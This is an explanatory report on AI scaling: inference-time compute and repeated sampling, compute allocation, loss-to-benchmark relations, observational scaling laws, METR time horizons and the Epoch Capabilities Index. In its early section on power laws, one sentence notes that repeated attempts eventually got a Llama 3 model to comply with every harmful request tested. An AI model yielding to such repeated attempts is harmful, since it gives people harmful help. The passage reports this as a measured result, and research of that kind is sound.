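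They showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose that a model solves half of the problems in a test with probability 0.1 per attempt, a quarter with probability 0.01, an eighth with probability 0.001, and so on. The share still unsolved is then

- after 10 attempts, 65%
- after 100 attempts, 33%
- after 1,000 attempts, 16%
- after 10,000 attempts, 8%

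Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share, which is a power law with an exponent of log 2/log 10, or 0.30. When coverage c is high, -log c is nearly equal to the unsolved share. With more attempts, the model quickly solves one group of problems, but a harder group always remains.

The problems left unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with a success rate p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional to p^b, the unsolved share falls as k^-b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient for a power-law decline and, under mild assumptions, necessary. The condition also explains an exception in tests of how often repeated attempts can get a model to comply with a harmful request. For one Llama 3 model, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded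 within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. The same model will have a different exponent on a benchmark with a different mix of difficulties. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to neat curves.

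The theory also reduces the compute needed to re-measure the exponent. Researchers can estimate how success rates are distributed across problems and calculate the exponent from that distribution, instead of fitting a line to the coverage curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method was as accurate as the usual fit and used between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the inference-time compute.

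### Recognising the correct answer

Coverage counts as performance only if a person or program can recognise the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and tests can usually do it for code. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues had to choose among answers by majority vote or with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting cannot select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model did little better.

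OpenAI had the same difficulty with a version of o1 trained further for programming, which could write much better programs than the ones it selected. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem, OpenAI reports that the system scored 213 points by choosing its submissions carefully and estimates that it would have scored 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

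Even automatic checkers make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In the programming contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct. Coverage curves for such problems therefore depend partly on luck with the tests.

### More time to answer or a larger model

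In Hex, one exchange rate held over a wide range of ratings. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, looked for a similar trade-off in a language model and found that it depended on the question. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on competition mathematics questions, which they sorted into five levels by how often the model solved them.

Researchers trained versions of the model to revise their own answers and a separate verifier to score each step of a solution. Spending all the compute on successive revisions worked best on easy questions, probably because the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the system had to choose among all the versions instead of taking the last. Matching the method to the difficulty of the question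 achieved the same accuracy as plain repeated sampling while using up to four times less compute.

Snell and colleagues then compared the model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and to run. If the smaller model can spend that difference on its answers, its inference-time compute can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M - 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 comes from training taking about six operations per parameter and token, while generation takes two. The more a model is used, the higher R is and the less extra compute is available per answer. With M = 14, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference-time compute if R is 0.16, but only about 16 times if R is 22.

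The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions, or when R was low. The larger model was usually better on the hardest questions, where extra inference-time compute helped very little, and often better when R was high. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one.

The comparison probably favored the smaller model in two ways. The larger model was trained on the same amount of data as the smaller one, which is probably not the best use of its compute. The smaller model also received information about each question's difficulty, and the comparison did not count the compute used to estimate it, which took 2,048 attempts per question. Methods have since improved. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on a mathematics test if the strategy is well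 chosen, though the best strategy again varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty.

### The curves OpenAI published with o1

In September 2024, OpenAI reported steady gains for o1 in two charts of its accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem, one plotted against training compute and the other against inference-time compute. The compute axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. The axes also have no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute any score took.

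Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) notes that the repeated-sampling curves of Brown and colleagues also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. The chart alone therefore cannot show that o1's learned reasoning scales better than plain repetition, although that is the essay's guess. Better evidence would be a curve that is steeper, or levels off higher, than the repeated-sampling curve over the same range of compute.

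The training axis is ambiguous too. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the axis probably shows only reinforcement learning compute, because if it showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that, in a test run outside OpenAI, o1 took 70 hours on 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes, or 140 times as long.

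### Fitting training and inference-time compute together

If developers know that a model will make many attempts at each problem, they may want to train a different model in the first place. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of attempts k to the two-term formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

L is now the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the new term is a constant and the formula reduces to the older law.

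Training takes 6ND operations, and the attempts take 2Nk operations per generated token. With a fixed compute budget for each, a larger model gets less training data and fewer attempts. The last term then grows with N, so the best model must be smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This follows from the formula, but only experiments can show how much smaller the model should be.

Roberts and colleagues fitted 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. With 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training, the best model on a word-prediction test had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. The compute budget for answering allowed it 27 attempts, and it reached a coverage of 49.9%. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3% with about two attempts. Small models with long training also did best on the other seven tasks. On the three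 tasks for which they fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task itself), small models still did best, although the best number of training tokens per parameter was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning.

When the formula was fitted without the 21 longest-trained models, it predicted their results with an average error of 2.8%. A second version, which modelled accuracy directly, had an error of 8.4%, and its recommended models were even smaller. The tested models are all tiny by current standards, the tasks are simple, and the score is coverage, which assumes there is some way to recognise the right answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) accepts the result for coverage under this way of counting compute, but finds no common exponent or generally best balance between model size and inference across the studies it reviews.

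The cost of serving many users gives developers another reason to train small models for longer, even if the model answers each question only once. Sardana and colleagues had already added this cost to the Chinchilla calculation and found that heavy use favours smaller models trained on more data. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Gemma 2 9B on about 890, far above Chinchilla's 20.

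Reinforcement learning does not seem to have this effect by itself. Shen and colleagues combined their law for chess models with the Chinchilla formula to find the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best amount of pretraining data stayed close to the Chinchilla recommendation. However, they scored single attempts and did not count the compute used to run the finished model. In the other two studies, counting that compute shifts the optimum towards smaller models.

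## Whether one measure of performance still predicts another

The laws in the previous sections predict performance from resources such as compute, data or the number of attempts. Other regularities link two measures of performance, such as a model's loss on web pages and its loss on books, or its loss and its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). These relations do not include compute, so a new method can change how much compute a given loss takes without affecting them. Experiments suggest that some of these relations barely change when the architecture changes, though they are much more reliable for knowledge and common sense than for mathematics.

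### Loss on one text and loss on another

Kaplan and colleagues trained their transformers only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but also measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text. As the models grew, loss on these other texts fell in parallel with loss on text like the training data, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Models with the same loss on the Reddit-linked pages did about equally well on the other texts, whether they were large and partway through training or smaller and fully trained, and regardless of their number of layers.

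A constant offset is the simplest case of a more general formula, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024). This is a shifted power law:

L_y - E_y = K (L_x - E_x)^κ

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on texts x and y, and E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses on those texts for a model trained on the given data. K and κ are fitted. If both equal 1, the two losses differ by a constant. If κ is 1.2, halving the reducible loss on x reduces the reducible loss on y to 44% of its earlier value. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that their fits still predicted well at 20 times the compute used for fitting.

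### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) investigated what determines the shape of this curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some came from published models and the rest from their own, which were Llama-type transformers or Mamba models with 59 to 420 million parameters. A state-space model such as Mamba carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, as a recurrent network does, but can process a training text in parallel.

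For each combination of architecture, data and tokeniser, they estimated the two irreducible losses from how loss fell with compute, then fitted K and κ. Next they changed one factor, trained new models from scratch and checked whether these lay on the old curve. They did this for loss on several collections of text and on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. For the benchmarks, they measured how well a model predicted the text of the correct answer given the question.

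| Factor | What they compared | Shift in the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Educational web pages, general web pages, a mixed collection | Large |
| Tokeniser | Vocabularies of about 128,000 and 50,000 tokens | Moderate |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT and Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | Negligible |
| Context length | About 1,000 to 3,000 tokens | Negligible |
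| Training settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | Negligible |

The tokeniser affects the curve partly because splitting the text differently changes the loss per token, even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Even a small difference in how two nearly identical tokenisers marked the start and end of a text moved the curve. Removing duplicates from a training collection did not move it.

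Switching from a transformer to Mamba therefore comes close to the best case, in which both the exponent and the prefactor carry over. But even a slight shift in loss can matter, since a 1% difference can correspond to a difference of about 20% in compute. The models were also small, and none was a mixture-of-experts model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think other architectures are unlikely to behave differently, but later results on sparse models give some reason to doubt this.

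### Why the relation can survive when the compute law changes

Suppose that the reducible losses on two texts both follow power laws in compute:

L_x - E_x = a C^-α

L_y - E_y = b C^-β

Solving the first equation for C and substituting into the second gives the shifted power law, with κ = β/α and K = b/a^κ. Compute does not appear in this law, so changing it moves a model along the curve without shifting the curve.

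Suppose that a new architecture needs a tenth of the compute to reach any given loss. Both losses fall as if the developer had used ten times as much compute, so the model moves further along the same curve. The same can be true if the gain grows with scale. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the compute exponent was 1.39 times as high for modern transformers as for LSTMs. If the exponent for a second text rose by the same factor, κ would not change, and a relation fitted to LSTMs would still describe transformers.

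The condition is that the new architecture saves the same amount of compute on both texts. The condition usually fails when the training data changes, because adding program code, for instance, helps more with code than with novels. It seems to hold approximately for Llama and Mamba. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that current architectures may learn very similar things from the same data, but leave this as an open question.

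Switching from LSTMs to transformers should lower loss more on long documents than on short messages, because LSTMs fall furthest behind transformers late in a text. The relation between those two losses would then probably shift, even if the relation between losses on two collections of texts of similar length did not.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people care less about loss than about what a model can do. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 transformers with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They related the average error rate on a set of benchmarks to the loss L:

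Error = e - k exp(-gL)

Here e is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and g are fitted. As loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error drops. Using models that took 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train in total, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, although that model took about 20 times as much compute. Their law for loss needed less than a tenth as much compute to fit as their prediction of error.

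This success depended on which tasks they averaged. They chose the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. They also found individual tasks harder to predict than the average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

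The relation also depended on the text used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Lourie and colleagues compared these models at equal loss on a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on program code. Small differences in procedure also affected the relation. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in data from another group, which used more answer choices per question.

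The figure of 39% probably understates how predictable benchmarks are for larger models. Many of the 46 tasks were too hard for the small models in the sample, and scores near chance contain little information. Sudden jumps also count as failures, because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Still, an average can follow a smooth curve when most of its components do not, so a good forecast of the average is little help in predicting any one skill.

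### Sparse models with the same loss and different abilities

Sparse models are a hard test of whether loss still predicts benchmark performance, because they can reach the same loss as dense models with much less computation per token. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted error equally well at every level of sparsity on benchmarks of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge. But in reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss.

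Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a larger failure of loss to predict performance in mathematics. They trained sparse models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. Adding experts always lowered the loss on both the training data and held-out text. Scores on general-knowledge questions and a common-sense test improved as the loss fell. But scores on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, even though the loss kept falling. Among models with equal loss, those with more active experts did better at mathematics. Programming scores followed a similar pattern in a separate set of models.

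The models' loss on the correct mathematical answers also got worse, so the decline is not simply a result of marking answers right or wrong. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning may need more computation per token, which inactive experts do not provide. It may also need more training per parameter, and each expert sees fewer tokens when there are more experts. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. With more data, the best model might well be sparser. For comparison, DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter.

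These results do not directly contradict those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose ten benchmarks included no mathematics word problems. Loss still predicted performance well on the kinds of task both studies covered. But Nakamura and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate or the initial parameters affected the link between loss and mathematics scores much as sparsity did, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no effect of training settings on their curves. The stability of these relations is therefore safer to treat as a result about particular tasks than as a general property of language models.

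### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning weakens the link further, because pretraining loss is measured before this training begins. Two models with the same pretraining loss can score very differently if only one has had this training.

The pretrained model still matters, though. Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to their sparse models, and in a separate test took a majority vote among 128 answers. Both methods raised scores, but the models with the lowest pretraining loss were still not the best at mathematics. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, by contrast, a lower pretraining loss led to a higher pass rate after reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss may therefore still be useful for comparing models with the same design and later training, but a poor guide for comparing models of different designs.

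Longer reasoning may help sparse models more than voting does. Abnar and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped their sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. If that also holds for models trained to reason at length, sparse models' disadvantage could be smaller in practice.

### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores rather than from loss. They collected the results of 77 published models on eight tests, which covered subjects including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a series of models of different sizes from one developer.

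Models that score well on one of these tests tend to score well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise a model's results. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum was close to an overall average and captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together the three captured about 97%.

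Calling these three numbers s_1, s_2 and s_3, the law for a model's score on some other task is

Score = 1/(1 + exp(-(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 + b)))

The weights w and the constant b are the same for all families. Within a family, each ability s rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slope and height of the line differ between families. A better architecture or better data can therefore change how efficiently a family turns compute into ability without changing the formula for the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that earlier laws for benchmarks used the same S-shaped form with compute in place of the abilities.

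Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The law was more accurate than one based on compute, including on tasks such as unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly. With so many models, the apparent jump turned out to be a steep but smooth sigmoid. This suggests that some of the tasks Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular would look more predictable with more data. A carefully chosen set of 12 models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so applying the method to a new benchmark requires testing only a few models.

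In a later, stricter test, the group published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and compared their predictions with the results of 20 newer models that September. The predictions were mostly accurate, though somewhat off for mathematics problems that the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

These tests included a few sparse models. The original 77 models included Mixtral, and the newer 20 included DeepSeek-V2 and Jamba, which also combines transformer and Mamba layers. A few sparse models among almost 100 would barely affect the overall error, so the tests are weak evidence that the law holds for sparse models. There is still some reason to expect it to hold, because the law uses a model's mathematics score, which would be lower if the model were worse at mathematics than its loss suggests.

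Ruan and colleagues' results may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, because the team collected its last models by 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI presented o1. The team did predict how much models would gain from step-by-step prompts and from a vote among five answers, but left fine-tuning and heavier use of inference-time compute to future work.

Later evidence on whether scores still predict one another is indirect, because it relates scores to compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined the best scores that models reach after all their training, for a given amount of pretraining compute. On most tasks, this upper limit followed a sigmoid that stayed stable over time, but in mathematical reasoning it kept rising. This would be expected if reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores without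 more pretraining, although other improvements could have the same effect.

One measure of performance might now predict another less well. Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems barely improved their models' results in code and science. A formula fitted to older models, in which these abilities rose together, would therefore overestimate the code and science results of a model with a high mathematics score. Training on a wider range of problems should reduce this error. Strong models also get nearly full marks on older tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them.

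### What a forecaster still has to add

Gadre and colleagues predicted scores from a compute budget by combining two laws, one relating compute to loss and the other relating loss to error. The first law needs refitting after a change of architecture. If the second still holds, a few small training runs that measure only loss are enough to update the forecast. For sparse models, this shortcut seems to work for general knowledge but not for mathematics, where the second law also needs refitting.

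Neither the second law nor an observational one contains a date or a cost. A forecaster can use a model's results on existing tests to estimate how well it would do as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks. Ruan and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with a formula fitted only to weaker models, without knowing how much compute OpenAI had used. But the formula can't be used to predict when a model with twice GPT-4's success rate will appear, because that also depends on how fast developers increase compute and how efficiently they use it.

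Ruan and colleagues express each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match its results. A model rated at 10^25 FLOP on this scale may have taken far less compute to train, if its developer had better data or a better architecture. The figure also excludes the compute the model uses to answer.

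## Trends in the capabilities of released models

Forecasters can also ignore compute and plot performance against each model's release date. Such a trend shows when performance improved, which scaling laws do not, but it doesn't explain why. The two most widely used series run from before the first reasoning models to well after them. One tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, and the other combines scores from many benchmarks. In both, progress sped up considerably during 2024.

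### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates time horizons. METR uses a suite of 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Software engineers usually make about four attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts every task several times without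 help.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, separately for each model:

log(p/(1-p)) = α - β log2(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes. α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how steeply p falls with each doubling of t. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

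A model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so a horizon for reliable work can be much shorter than the reported one.

METR estimates each model's horizon separately, without using release dates, and then plots the horizons against time. The straight line on the logarithmic plot is therefore an observation about the models rather than an assumption of the method.

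A horizon of five hours refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark spans the whole range from early models to recent ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that model m's score on benchmark b follows a sigmoid σ:

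Score = σ(α_b (C_m - D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 5, a model whose capability is 0.2 units above the difficulty scores 73%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three scores or fewer, because the method depends on overlap between models' benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on the benchmarks of both. Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change how well the numbers fit, so they fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

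The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, but the best capability score at each date rose roughly linearly over time. Capability scores were also linearly related to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and this relation explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Steady growth on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. About 4.5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon, based on the fitted relation and the two fixed scores.

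For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average, but one number cannot describe everything a model does. Claude models, for example, did better than their index score predicted on a benchmark of software bugs and worse on one that involved images.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 it revised its task suite, and its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while the long-run estimate hardly changed. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, using a further set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

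| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, long-run trend | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Original suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Revised suite, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 tasks | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The drop from 165 to 131 days came mostly from a change in the tasks, so it can't be read simply as models improving faster and faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the revision kept the method and enlarged the task suite. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, adds that METR included more long tasks and removed flawed ones. A new suite steepens the trend if it lowers the horizons of early models or raises those of later ones. For instance, METR originally estimated GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes, while Nguyen and Fithian, using the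 revised suite and a slightly different fit, estimated it at about 4.

But the new tasks did not create the acceleration. On the original suite, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Data published by Epoch AI show how the change looked within one company:

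| OpenAI model | Release | Time horizon, original suite | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 9 minutes | 129.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 150.0 |

GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, came 20 months after GPT-4 and had a horizon only a little longer. A month later, o1 had a horizon four times as long, and from o1 to GPT-5 the horizon doubled about every four months. The horizon of one company's models, measured on the same tasks, therefore jumped and then grew faster than before. The index, which is based on different tests, shows the same pattern.

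The November 2026 figure is harder to interpret because the models and the tasks both changed. METR needed new tasks because the strongest models could complete nearly all the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old suite had few very long tasks, and METR had estimated the lengths of most of them rather than measuring them. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

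A doubling time of 3.6 months does not necessarily mean that growth sped up again during 2026. It equals tenfold growth per year, the rate that *METR Time Horizons* had already found in recent models when METR revised its suite. The 131-day doubling time came from a longer period, starting in 2023, that included the slower growth before reasoning models. A trend fitted only to recent models would give a shorter doubling time even if the growth rate had not changed since 2025.

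Some of the new tasks also call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The measured trend applies best to work whose results can be checked automatically.

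### One break or continuous acceleration

Epoch AI first looked for the change in the index by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. It used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. In the best fit, the break falls on 8 April 2024, and the index grows by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. By the conversion above, these rates correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.5 months, close to the oldest and newest of METR's estimates. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

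The size and date of the break are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, 90% of the estimates put the speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and the break between March 2023 and August 2024. Even the later date is before OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, but reasoning models could still be the cause. The two fitted lines have to meet, so the fit cannot include a sudden jump and may approximate one by placing the break earlier.

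Ho and colleagues found nearly the same result, a 1.95-fold acceleration with a break in April 2024. When they tested their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A break that this method finds in one series is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to investigate further.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it compares eight curve shapes on four measures of capability. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. One shape was a single straight line. Two others were made of straight lines whose trend could change, either at a break chosen from the data or between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The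 other five curved upward smoothly, ranging from one that accelerated only logarithmically to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve shape by its predictions. It fitted the curves to the earliest data, such as time horizons up to January 2024, and measured their errors on later models. It then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the average error over the six months after the fitting data ended.

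Epoch AI also prepared each series in four ways. The first used only models that set a record, and the second used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best available score on each day. The fourth did the same but filled in the gaps between records gradually, to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

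For three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times faster. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break might not be visible even if there was one.

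The three series that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up less on work that is hard to check. WeirdML fits this explanation only partly. A program scores it too, so its different result would have to come from the conditions under which models work. Developers also began to use more inference-time compute in the same months, so we cannot separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning by timing alone.

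Epoch AI tested the two-line description on data held back from the fit, but it chose to divide the models this way after reasoning models had already succeeded, so the description benefited somewhat from hindsight. Several of the smooth curves also predicted well on each measure. To see how close they came, Epoch AI removed individual observations or blocks of days and checked whether another curve would then have predicted best. It counted a curve among the best if this happened in at least 5% of cases. On this test, it could not identify one precise growth rate.

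Time horizons grew exponentially before 2024 and appear to have kept doing so since reasoning models arrived, but the doubling time has shortened, so forecasts based on the old one are now much too low. If growth is accelerating continuously, even the exponential form needs replacing. Continuous acceleration is hard to distinguish at first from a constant, shorter doubling time. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. If the doubling time falls to three months in the second year, the horizon grows 128-fold, but a forecaster would see no difference until that second year.

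### What the trends measure

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such charts have no good vertical axis. To say that progress is exponential, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Available measures are related to capability but not identical to it, and may distort it in unknown ways. For example, the same models improve along straight lines on the ECI but exponentially in time horizon, and the data do not establish either as the true picture of capability.

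This objection is serious for claims about how fast AI is improving in general, but it matters less for narrower forecasts. Minutes of human work are a real unit, and a forecaster can predict when models will complete day-long software tasks without deciding how much better that makes them. The 2024 acceleration depends on the choice of scale, since stretching the upper part of an axis can turn a straight line into an upward curve. The index and the logarithm of the time horizon come from largely different tests, but they agree closely and both show the acceleration, which is some evidence that the choice of scale didn't create it. However, both methods assume that success follows an S-shaped curve in ability, so they could share a distortion.

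Nguyen and Fithian found such a distortion in the time horizon. METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI models by the same amount each time the time a human needs doubles. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that can only stay level or rise, fitted to the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

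Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the spline was just fitting noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era.

They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures the task lengths on its axis. The close match also makes it unlikely that the flat stretch produced the 2024 acceleration in METR's figures. A steady rise in ability would make correctly converted horizons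 jump between 2 and 30 minutes, but METR's straight-line formula largely removes this jump.

More importantly, difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take people longer than a day, and another flat or steep stretch would change the doubling time even if the models stayed the same. Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to success in understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

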